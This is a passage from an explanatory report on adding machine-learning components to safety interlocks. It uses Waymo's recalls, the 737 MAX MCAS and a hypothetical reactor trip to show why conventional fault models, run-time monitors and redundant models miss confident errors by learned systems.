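The conventional protections on the road were signs and cones, which work only if a driver recognises and obeys them. A concrete barrier would stop the car regardless. Waymo suspended some freeway driving and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when it detected a possible one. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

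The failures returned in the autumn, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, but Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that three cars entered a coned-off freeway three days later. A Waymo car then tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

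California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. It filed a new recall on 19 November. At the end of the month, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles and that the company was still working on a permanent fix. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This is much easier to enforce than a better response to cones, because the car only needs to know which road it is on.

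Waymo filed another recall the same day, over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall came after a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. In both this collision and the Uber crash, the car may have lost information it had already obtained. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

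In another recall, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them slow down for standing water and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). Slowing down suggests that a car had detected something unusual, so it may have misjudged whether it could get through. Waymo restricted where the vehicles could drive while it worked on a fix.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A system can make this kind of confident error without machine learning. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing's angle to the oncoming air appeared dangerously steep. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and in both accidents that sensor read far too high.

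MCAS followed its fixed rules correctly, but those rules let it act on a false measurement. It had no confidence score to examine. It kept pushing the nose down after the pilots corrected it, because the false reading persisted.

On earlier 737s, if a pilot pulled back on the control column, a conventional switch stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that switch because pilots might well be pulling back in the situations MCAS was meant for. Pilots could still turn off the electric motor that moved the tail, but they first had to work out what was happening amid several conflicting warnings.

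Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer push the nose down further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes don't depend on whether the error came from a broken sensor or a learned estimate, so the same precautions could apply to a learned component that supplies a measurement to an interlock.

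### Factories and hospitals

Public records describe few accidents outside transport in which a learned component overrode an interlock. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a man who was checking its sensor. News reports said the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables. They did not establish whether its recognition software used machine learning, or why the power was on while he was within reach, so the case may have more to do with ordinary machine guarding than with AI.

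Medicine offers better evidence of missed hazards than of overridden protections. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used learned model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and found that it missed 67% of patients who developed it. The model could add warnings but not cancel anyone else's, so the patients it missed kept their existing protection unless staff relaxed because it had given no warning.

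The lack of industrial cases has at least two possible explanations. Companies may rarely let learned components block a safety function, since the standards discourage it. They may also keep incidents private, especially if nobody was hurt. The public record can't show which explanation matters more.

### How often do driverless cars injure people?

A list of failures doesn't show how they compare with human drivers' mistakes. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company claims a 95% reduction for serious crashes.

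These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and traffic. Still, an 82% difference over that distance is too large to be luck. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. US drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate 270 million miles would produce only about three. One or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the comparison.

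A low average injury rate can also hide a repeated failure in an unusual situation, just as good average calibration can hide a rare hazard. Closed freeway lanes make up a tiny share of Waymo's driving, so its cars could enter them fairly often without changing that rate much.

To compare the cars with an interlock, each encounter with a closed lane can count as a demand. The cars had 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. If they encountered 1,000 closures in that time, they failed on 1.1% of demands, which would be in the SIL 1 band. If they encountered 100,000, the failure rate was 0.011%, which would be in the SIL 3 band. Reports of the recall don't give the number of closures, so outsiders can't tell which is closer.

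Uber's record shows that an uneventful history can reveal little about a system's flaws. Before the fatal crash, its test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. In the preceding 18 months, the company's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the Uber car in 33 of these, so managers would have had little reason to suspect a problem with how the software handled pedestrians.

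### What the incident record leaves out

Companies write their own recall filings, which focus on what the car did and what the company changed. The standard form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in its filings on school buses, construction zones and floods. It gave part of the explanation for the first two elsewhere on the form. None of these filings contains second-by-second data like the data the NTSB published on the Uber crash.

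Even simple counts may be missing. NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" with school buses, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden. Cruise at first left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

An investigation also doesn't establish that the software made a mistake. NHTSA opened one in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). At that stage, the agency had only begun to examine whether the car had been driving cautiously enough.

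The largest gap in accident reports is errors that do no harm. If a learned component wrongly cancels an interlock and the pressure happens to fall again, there may be no accident to investigate. Correct cancellations leave even less trace. Without counts of both kinds of cancellation, we can learn from accident reports how a wrong judgement defeats a protection, but not how often this happens.

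## Why do conventional fault models miss these errors?

Engineers can't tell from accident reports how often a learned component would wrongly cancel an interlock, so they have to estimate this before the plant starts up. They work from a fault model, a deliberately simplified list of the ways each part of a system can fail. For a pressure transmitter, the list might be "no signal", "stuck at one value", "reads too high" and "reads too low". The Bureau of Indian Standards explains that one entry often covers several physical effects, because different chains of events lead to similar errors. For example, a cut wire and a dead power supply both count as "no signal".

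When an engineer applies the list of hardware faults to every part, the analysis is complete only for the faults on that list. No such list includes the error the reactor's checker made when it cancelled a necessary trip by outputting "sensor fault, 0.98".

### Random and systematic failures

Random hardware failures come from wear or physical damage. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will jam, but records from thousands of valves give a fairly dependable average failure rate, such as the λ in the formula λT/2. Replacing the jammed valve restores the protection.

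A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or production, and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives as an example a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. A new copy of the program has the same fault, and only a change to the design removes it.

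The checker's error is systematic, because the same readings from a stuck gas valve will always produce the same "sensor fault".

Engineers set numerical targets for hardware failures but usually not for mistakes in software. In aviation, the more harm a software failure could do, the more rigorous the development process has to be, and that rigour is meant to find and correct the mistakes (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). A calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) therefore covers worn valves and failed sensors, and rests on the assumption that good development has dealt with the software. That assumption is much weaker for a learned component, because several of the usual techniques need a written specification to check the software against.

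### An analysis row for the learned checker

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. An engineer lists the parts of a system, writes down each way a part can fail, and works out what the failure would do to the whole. This is part of such an analysis for the checker:

| How the checker fails | Cause | Effect | What detects it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output | Processor stops | Trip still acts | A timer that expects regular output | From hardware records |
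| Output out of range, such as a confidence of 1.7 | Corrupted memory | Trip still acts, because the logic rejects the value | A range check | From hardware records |
| Valid output, wrong meaning: "sensor fault, 0.98" during a real over-pressure | No broken part | Trip does not act | Nothing | Unknown |

Only the last row is dangerous, and the engineer can't fill it in. As with the classifier's wrong "normal, 0.98", nothing is broken and no diagnostic would detect the error. The engineer also has no failure rate to enter, because hardware records cover how often processors stop, not how often gas valves produce misleading readings.

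An engineer can write this row in an FMEA, but the method gives little help with finding it or deciding how much it matters. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that engineers rank the rows by a risk priority number, which they get by multiplying scores for how severe the effect is, how likely the failure is and how hard it is to detect. On a scale of 1 to 10, the last row deserves 10 for severity and 10 for difficulty of detection. But the team has no data to choose between a likelihood of 1, which gives a risk priority number of 100, and a likelihood of 5, which gives 500.

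*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) similarly argues that conventional methods in general have worked well for hardware failures and for physical quantities that drift from their proper values, but help less with software behaviour and how people interact with machines.

### A fault tree for the trip

In fault tree analysis, engineers start with a hazard and work down through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR gates, until they reach events that need no further explanation. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015).

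A small tree for the reactor's trip has four causes:

trip fails = (sensor fails) OR (logic fails) OR (valve fails) OR (checker wrongly outputs "sensor fault")

Any one of these events defeats the trip, so when their probabilities are small, the trip's PFD is roughly their sum. The first three add up to the original PFD of 0.0005. If the checker misjudges 2% of real over-pressures, the total is 0.0205, and the trip reduces the risk by a factor of about 49 instead of 2,000.

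An engineer following the usual practice would probably leave out the fourth event. Pai notes that the recommended practice in aviation excludes errors in conventional software from the tree. The engineer would include the checker's hardware, but its failures would add almost nothing to the calculated PFD because the trip still acts if the checker crashes. The arithmetic would be correct, but the calculated PFD would stay at 0.0005, in the SIL 3 band, while the true figure was in the SIL 1 band.

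### What self-diagnostics assume

Safety controllers also test themselves while they run. They check that values are in range, that outputs arrive on time and that stored data have not changed. Some run every calculation on two processors and compare the results.

Engineers describe the quality of these tests by their diagnostic coverage, C, which is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. If the controller shuts the plant down as soon as it detects a failure, only the undetected failures stay hidden until the next manual test:

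PFD ≈ (1 − C) × λT/2

With a coverage of 90%, a PFD of 0.0005 falls to 0.00005.

Each of these tests relies on knowing the right result in advance, such as a stored checksum or the output of the second processor. Nobody knows in advance whether the pressure will be real. If it is, two processors running the same model will still agree on "sensor fault, 0.98", and the output will pass every other test too. Uber's software in Tempe likewise reported no system failure while it kept changing its label for the woman in the road. Diagnostic coverage of 99% means that the tests detect 99% of the failures on the engineers' list, and the figure doesn't account for errors missing from that list.

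### The missing specification

Engineers normally look for systematic faults by tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out. Suppose a programmer had written the checker by hand:

sensor fault = (pressure jumps within one second) AND (temperature stays flat)

A reviewer who knew the plant might read a written rule and ask what happens if the gas supply valve sticks open. The learned checker may follow much the same rule, but only as a pattern spread across thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the reviewer has no line to question. Khlaaf explains that a model's developers decide how it learns without deciding what it learns.

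The requirement "detect every real over-pressure" is only partly exact. Engineers can define a real over-pressure as a true vessel pressure above the limit, but they can't write down which combinations of readings indicate one. If they could, they would not need a learned checker. As the Bureau of Indian Standards notes, relying on training data in place of a written description leaves no individual statements to trace or verify.

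Pedestrian detection is even harder to specify, because the goal itself is vague. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a French industrial research group, starts with a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines a person as a human, which doesn't help engineers describe one in pixels. The group concludes that developers must treat the dataset as part of the specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness and completeness.

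The Bureau of Indian Standards offers a partial counter-example. Existing standards for person detection set measurable requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can test any technology against such a requirement, including a learned model, but they still have to show that a person in an unusual position would produce those pixel values.

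Without a specification, some familiar checks are much less useful. For example, software testers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run. A neural network's code mostly repeats a few multiplications and additions, so a single input can run nearly every line while testing almost nothing the model has learned.

Repairs are also harder to verify. In conventional software, engineers usually keep protective measures separate so they can test each one alone. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that training data added to address one risk can affect how the model handles others. If developers add a hundred recordings of stuck gas valves to the training data, they must retest the checker on everything else.

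Mathematical proof can't yet rule out the errors that conventional fault models miss. According to the National Academies, formal methods for neural networks cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

### How many demands a test needs

Suppose the checker misses a real over-pressure with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n demands without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below some target, engineers need enough demands that a checker exactly at the target would pass no more than 5% of the time:

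(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of demands:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a target of 0.0005, this comes to 5,990 demands. The reactor has one demand every five years, so the test would take about 30,000 plant-years, or 30 years for a company with 1,000 identical reactors. The table gives the same calculation for the upper limit of each SIL band.

| PFD to demonstrate | Demands without a miss | Plant-years at one demand in five years |
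|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 (SIL 1) | 29 | 145 |
| Below 0.01 (SIL 2) | 299 | 1,495 |
| Below 0.001 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 14,975 |
| Below 0.0001 (SIL 4) | 29,956 | 149,780 |

A company with 30 similar reactors could collect enough operating experience to support a SIL 1 claim in about five years, but operating experience can't realistically support the stronger claim that this trip needs.

The figures in the table are also minimums. If the checker misses one demand during the test, the number required rises from 6,000 to about 9,500. If developers retrain the checker, they have a new component and must start counting again. The demands must be independent, so 6,000 slightly altered copies of ten recordings would not meet the requirement.

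The same mathematics applies to ordinary interlocks, but engineers can get around it by testing them. A valve responds to a command in the same way whatever the reason for the command, so staff can test it at any time. They can't test the checker this way. If a technician feeds in a false high reading, the pressure signal jumps while the temperature stays flat, which is the pattern the checker learned to recognise as a sensor fault. The checker would correctly cancel the test trip, so the test would not show how it responds to a real over-pressure.

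### What simulation adds

A simulator can supply 6,000 over-pressures without endangering anyone. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, using a simulator also means that engineers can combine faults in ways they could never try in a real plant and that they always know the right answer.

But the formula is valid only if the simulated demands resemble the real ones. Suppose a stuck gas valve causes 20% of real over-pressures, and the checker misses all of them. If the simulator models only runaway reactions, the checker could pass all 6,000 tests. The formula would then give a PFD below 0.0005, even though the true figure is 0.2.

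Engineers can do better by splitting the demands by cause:

PFD = sum over all causes of (share of real demands) × (miss rate for that cause)

Developers can simulate a rare cause as often as they like, then weight the result by that cause's share of demands. Suppose the checker misses 0.1% of runaway reactions, which make up 80% of demands, and 5% of stuck valves, which make up the other 20%. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108. Missed stuck valves account for more than 90% of that, so the developers know to work on those next. The National Academies recommend organising the whole development process around scenarios like these, with lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm.

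The shares have to come from plant records, though, which contain very few real over-pressures. The sum also omits any cause that nobody thought of.

Physical tests can show whether a simulator is realistic, and they include effects that simulators often lack, such as hardware delays. Even so, Delseny and colleagues list predicting error rates in operation from error rates on a dataset as an unsolved problem. The National Academies add that some of the assumptions behind the tests can't be checked before deployment, particularly those about unfamiliar inputs.

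### Can a learned model have a failure probability?

Experts disagree about whether a number for the checker belongs in a fault tree at all. Pai argues that it does. Although a trained model's errors are systematic, the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, and so the errors do too. The failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

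If the checker fails only when the gas valve sticks, its failure probability is the share of real over-pressures that a stuck valve causes. This probability therefore depends on the plant as well as the checker. If the valves age and stick more often, it rises even though nobody has changed the checker.

Pai works through an example in which a camera system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The fault tree allows the system to miss a sign in at most 0.0002 of taxi operations. The system takes 12 images on the approach and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. If the detector misses 10% of single images, independently each time, the chance of it missing seven or more, and so failing to confirm the sign, is about 0.00005. A detector with a fairly ordinary error rate could therefore meet a strict target. Pai calculates that developers would need at least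 26,393 independent samples to be confident that the detector's measured error rate was close enough to the true one.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the detector's misses are independent from one image to the next. If 10% of signs are so dirty that the detector misses them in all 12 images, the system fails 10% of the time, which is 500 times the target rate. Pai states the assumption openly, and the example is forgiving because the pilot also looks for the sign and the safety analysis rates the consequences of a failure as minor.

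Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, also proposes adding neural network test results to risk models, with a separate failure probability for each range of inputs. The paper would treat AI failures as dependent on other failures, whereas analysts have usually assumed they are independent. Assuming dependence suits the checker because it is most likely to be wrong when something unusual has already gone wrong in the plant.

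Khlaaf considers failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems. Engineers developed these methods for parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas a learned model fails systematically and in ways nobody has seen before. Khlaaf recommends analysing the whole system instead, starting from a precise description of the conditions it will operate in.

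This is a good objection to borrowing hardware failure rates for software, but it is less convincing against Pai, whose probability comes from the inputs and not from wear. Their real disagreement is over whether anyone can know how often each kind of input will occur. Developers can photograph thousands of airport signs, but they can't collect thousands of real over-pressures, so Pai's approach is much more promising for the aircraft than for the reactor.

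Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls a learned model an oracle, meaning a subsystem that answers questions about some subject. Ladkin agrees that the techniques in IEC's general functional safety standard don't handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and adds that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial. Ladkin suggests judging an oracle by whether its questions have definite answers, whether its answers are accurate, and whether it can justify them with a chain of reasoning. The checker's question has a definite answer, since a transmitter is either faulty or not, but the checker's accuracy is poor when a gas valve sticks, and it gives no reasoning.

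Ladkin mainly criticizes the international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, which describes an AI system as a model plus an ordinary algorithm that queries it. That description doesn't fit an experimental NASA F-15 in which a neural network helped generate the flight-control commands. Ladkin still considers hazard analysis necessary. Engineers should find out which queries the system will send to the model, then make the case that the model's responses to them are accurate.

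### Extending the older methods

Other engineers think the existing methods mainly need better lists of failure modes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds miscalibration, invented facts and unsound reasoning to FMEA, and gives causes, warning signs and controls for the failures it lists. The Bureau of Indian Standards mentions classification FMEA, a version for perception systems that sort what they detect into classes. An engineer who treats each wrong label as a failure mode will list the checker's dangerous error as a matter of course.

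The Bureau of Indian Standards also describes process FMEA, which engineers can apply to the training process. The "parts" are then steps such as collecting and labelling data. For the checker, one row might be:

| Step | What goes wrong | Effect | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect recordings of real over-pressures | Every recording comes from a runaway reaction | Checker treats a flat temperature as a sign of a sensor fault | Compare the recordings with the causes listed in the plant's hazard analysis |

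This row could have exposed the checker's error before training began. The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends a similar comparison for test data. Developers should confirm that every hazardous scenario has enough data, that the data cover its variations, and that small changes to an input don't change the result. These checks depend on the hazard analysis. If nobody listed a stuck gas valve as a cause of over-pressure, the comparison won't show that anything is missing.

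System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a system's commands instead of its parts. Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then ask when each command would be unsafe, which can happen even if no part has failed. The checker's command, "cancel the trip", is unsafe whenever the true pressure is above the limit. The engineers then look for reasons the checker might give that command at such a time, such as a misleading flat temperature reading.

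STPA neither needs nor produces a failure rate, so it can't show whether the trip still meets SIL 3. It also can't identify every input the model would misjudge. It is good for prompting designers to ask whether the checker should be able to cancel the trip at all.

The car industry has a related approach called safety of the intended functionality. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that older analyses concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. In the newer approach, engineers search for situations in which a system working as intended is dangerous, improve the design, and search again. This describes the checker's error well, but engineers still have the same difficulty finding situations they have not yet imagined.

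### Do the extended methods find more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees in a controlled experiment. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each. The researchers then counted the safety requirements the groups wrote.

| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
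|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best, but some of its lead over FMEA came from the extra time, since it produced only about 10% more per minute of work. The sessions lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may also have run out of time. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they show how the combined output divides among the methods, not how many real requirements each method missed. None of the three systems contained a learned component, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis.

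Experienced engineers have reported gains too. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a case study in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They identified hazards, especially ones involving software and human factors, that the standard aviation process had left out, even though that process includes both FMEA and fault trees. Leveson developed STPA, so this was not an independent test. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. That study concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the paper's account of it does not compare STPA with FMEA.

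Only one of these comparisons deals with learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, which extends STPA to the development process and to the individual functions of a learned model. In its comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA took longer and was more complicated. The researchers were testing their own method, and a method that examines more steps will produce a longer list of hazards. A more convincing trial would give separate teams the same learned component, with errors known to the organisers, and count how many each team found.

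## Can run-time monitors and redundancy catch the errors?

A run-time monitor watches a learned component in use and tries to detect when its output is wrong. It has no correct answer to compare with, so it checks for signs that often accompany errors, such as an unusual input. In the reactor, a monitor could reject the checker's "sensor fault, 0.98", and the trip would act as if there were no checker. Engineers can also install a second model and cancel a trip only when both models output "sensor fault". Both measures catch some errors, but published results fall far short of what the reactor's trip needs.

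Ferreira and colleagues group monitors by whether they examine the model's input, its internal values or its output. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on the same task. They trained a small neural network to find the runway in computer-generated pictures of a landing approach. It made a mistake in 20.2% of 2,212 new pictures.

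### Is the input unlike the training data?

Their input monitor works in three steps:

1. Measure four properties of every training picture: brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges.
2. For each property, find the range that covers all but the most extreme training pictures, such as the outer 1%.
3. Measure the same properties in each new picture, and reject the picture if any of them is outside its range.

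This monitor caught 20% of the pictures the network got wrong, but it also rejected 19% of those the network got right. Rejecting 19% of pictures at random would catch about 19% of the errors, so the monitor was hardly better than chance.

The monitor's results varied more when the researchers degraded the pictures. With light random noise, it caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the pictures. With a medium frosted blur, it caught 16% of the errors. Rejecting almost every picture is acceptable if such noise is rare and the aircraft has another way to land safely.

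More sensitive detectors compare a new input with individual training examples. A nearest-neighbour detector, for instance, turns each picture into a list of the network's internal values, measures the distance to the closest training pictures, and rejects the new picture if that distance is too large. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 22 detectors on pictures from an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks to recognise certain foods, then showed them new ones. The table gives the share of these new foods that each detector accepted as familiar.

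| Detector | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low softmax confidence | 69% | 88% |
| Distance from the centre of each class (Mahalanobis) | 48% | 68% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44% | 66% |
| Correlations between internal values (GRAM), the best of the 22 | 36% | 55% |

The networks were 93% to 96% accurate on familiar foods and fairly well calibrated, so this weakness didn't show in either measure. GRAM rejected nearly all photographs of unrelated scenes, but in a test on almonds it accepted 58% of cigarette butts.

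*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result on 655 photographs of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best combination of an ordinary classifier and one of 21 detectors accepted 64% of them. These photographs are unusually hard because people had mistaken each one for an ImageNet class when they built the collection.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

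Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors, because models also make mistakes on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector by using the known origin of each test picture. The detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors when the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, and it missed more when they were degraded or adversarial.

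That 7% may be optimistic for real use, where unfamiliar inputs are often rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the model gets all of them wrong, along with 6% of the other 9,900. It makes 100 + 594 = 694 errors, and the perfect detector catches only the 100 on unfamiliar inputs, or 14%.

The detector would also reject correct outputs. In one test by Guérin and colleagues, brightening the pictures reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If the brightened pictures count as unfamiliar, the detector is meant to reject all of them, including the four in five that the network still gets right.

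A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs would probably also miss the reactor checker's dangerous error, because a stuck gas valve produces readings that look like familiar transmitter failures.

### Do the model's internal values look normal?

A monitor can instead compare the model's internal values with those that accompanied correct outputs in the past. The one in the runway experiment draws boxes around them:

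1. Run the network on the training pictures and record its last-layer scores for every correct detection.
2. Group similar records, and note the lowest and highest value of each score within each group. These limits form a box.
3. In use, accept a detection only if all its scores fall inside one of the boxes.

For the reactor classifier, suppose the box for correct "normal" outputs runs from 2 to 6 on the "normal" score and from −1 to 1 on the "over-pressure" score. Scores of 9 and 0 would give a confidence of 99.99%, but the monitor would reject them because 9 is outside the box. The monitor is therefore useful against the extreme confidence that networks can produce on inputs far from their training data. But the wrong "normal, 0.98" came from scores of 4 and 0, which are inside the box, so the monitor would accept it.

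Dario and colleagues also tested fixed limits on the aircraft's position and angle, assuming that separate sensors would measure both. The percentages in this table follow from their results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Picture properties | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes around internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

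The boxes gave the best ratio of caught errors to false alarms, but they did badly on degraded pictures. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of pictures, and the boxes caught only 6% of those errors. The monitor relies on values that the network computes, so noise that causes errors in the network can cause errors in the monitor too.

### What uncertainty estimates add

Developers can also estimate how uncertain the model is. One way is to train an ensemble, a set of models with different random starting values, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose five versions of the checker give "sensor fault" probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30. The average is 0.76, which is below the 0.95 threshold, so the trip acts. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, takes less computation. It runs a single model several times with different units randomly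 switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

Disagreement among checkers is a stronger reason to distrust an output than agreement is to trust it. If all five checkers learned from the same recordings that a flat temperature reading means a sensor fault, they may all output 0.98 when a stuck valve is the real cause.

### Is the output possible and consistent?

Some outputs are obviously wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe laboratory tests of a self-driving golf cart. When they put a panel with a picture of a car in front of the cart, the vision software often labelled the panel "bed". Because a road vehicle has little need to recognise beds, one remedy they considered was to ignore that label and use the next most likely one, which was often "car".

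A monitor can also check whether outputs are consistent over time. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its label for the woman in the road, and a monitor could have treated those changes as a reason to slow down. Inconsistent outputs can also cause false alarms. The golf cart's software sometimes classified a stationary object at a safe distance as too close, and a single such reading made the cart brake to a complete stop. The developers proposed waiting for several brake signals in a row. This would prevent some unnecessary stops, but it would also delay braking whenever the cart did need to stop.

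Engineers can calculate the limits for physical quantities. If the reactor's pipes can't raise the pressure by more than 0.5 bar a second, a learned pressure estimate that jumps by 3 bar in a second must be wrong. A steady estimate of 6 bar would pass this check even if the true pressure were 14 bar.

For language models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested a consistency check that needs no correct answers:

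1. Write a claim and its exact opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72".
2. Ask the model about each claim separately.
3. If it accepts both, record an error, because one of them must be false.

This check raises no false alarms as long as exactly one of the claims is true. The researchers tested it on pairs drawn from 15 open models. After correction for a tendency to answer yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the cases in which both models accepted the same false claim. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, and the check can't distinguish such consistent answers from correct ones. A model that answers "yes" to "the transmitter has failed" and "no" to "the transmitter is working" would pass the check even during a real over-pressure.

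### How many errors remain?

A monitor reduces the model's miss rate in proportion to the misses it catches:

remaining miss rate = model's miss rate × share of misses the monitor fails to catch

Suppose the checker misjudges 2% of real over-pressures and a monitor catches half of these errors. The remaining error rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Adding the trip's own PFD of 0.0005 gives 0.0105, so the trip reduces the risk by a factor of about 95. That is better than 49 without the monitor, but far below the original 2,000. The monitor would have to catch 97.5% of the checker's errors for the uncaught ones to add no more than 0.0005.

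Engineers must measure the monitor's catch rate on dangerous errors alone. Suppose that in testing the checker makes 90 harmless errors, in which it outputs "real" for a faulty transmitter, and ten dangerous ones, in which it outputs "sensor fault" for a real over-pressure. If the monitor catches all 90 harmless errors and one dangerous one, it catches 91% of all errors but only 10% of the dangerous ones. The remaining miss rate is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, ten times the 0.0018 calculated from the overall catch rate.

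For the runway results, Dario and colleagues counted a picture as wrong if the network either missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, so the 48% doesn't measure how many missed runways the monitors caught.

A monitor's false alarms also matter, because they bring back spurious trips that the checker was installed to prevent. If the monitor rejected 39% of correct "sensor fault" outputs, the reactor would again have about 0.8 spurious trips a year, compared with two before the checker was installed.

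### Two models instead of one

Now suppose that engineers install two checkers and cancel a trip only if both output "sensor fault". Each misses 2% of real over-pressures. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same one with probability

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

Independence is a strong assumption, because one cause can defeat both checkers at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a cause that always affects both, such as a stuck gas valve. These shared misses occur in 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 of over-pressures. Each checker also has separate misses at a rate of 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014, and these coincide only by chance:

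0.006 + 0.014 × 0.014 ≈ 0.0062, or 0.62%

The two checkers therefore miss about 15 times as many over-pressures as the independent calculation suggests. More models barely help if the shared cause affects all of them:

| Number of checkers | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if 30% have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.60% |

Adding a second checker makes the trip more likely to fail if either checker can cancel it alone. The trip would then fail whenever at least one checker was wrong, which is about 3.4% of over-pressures.

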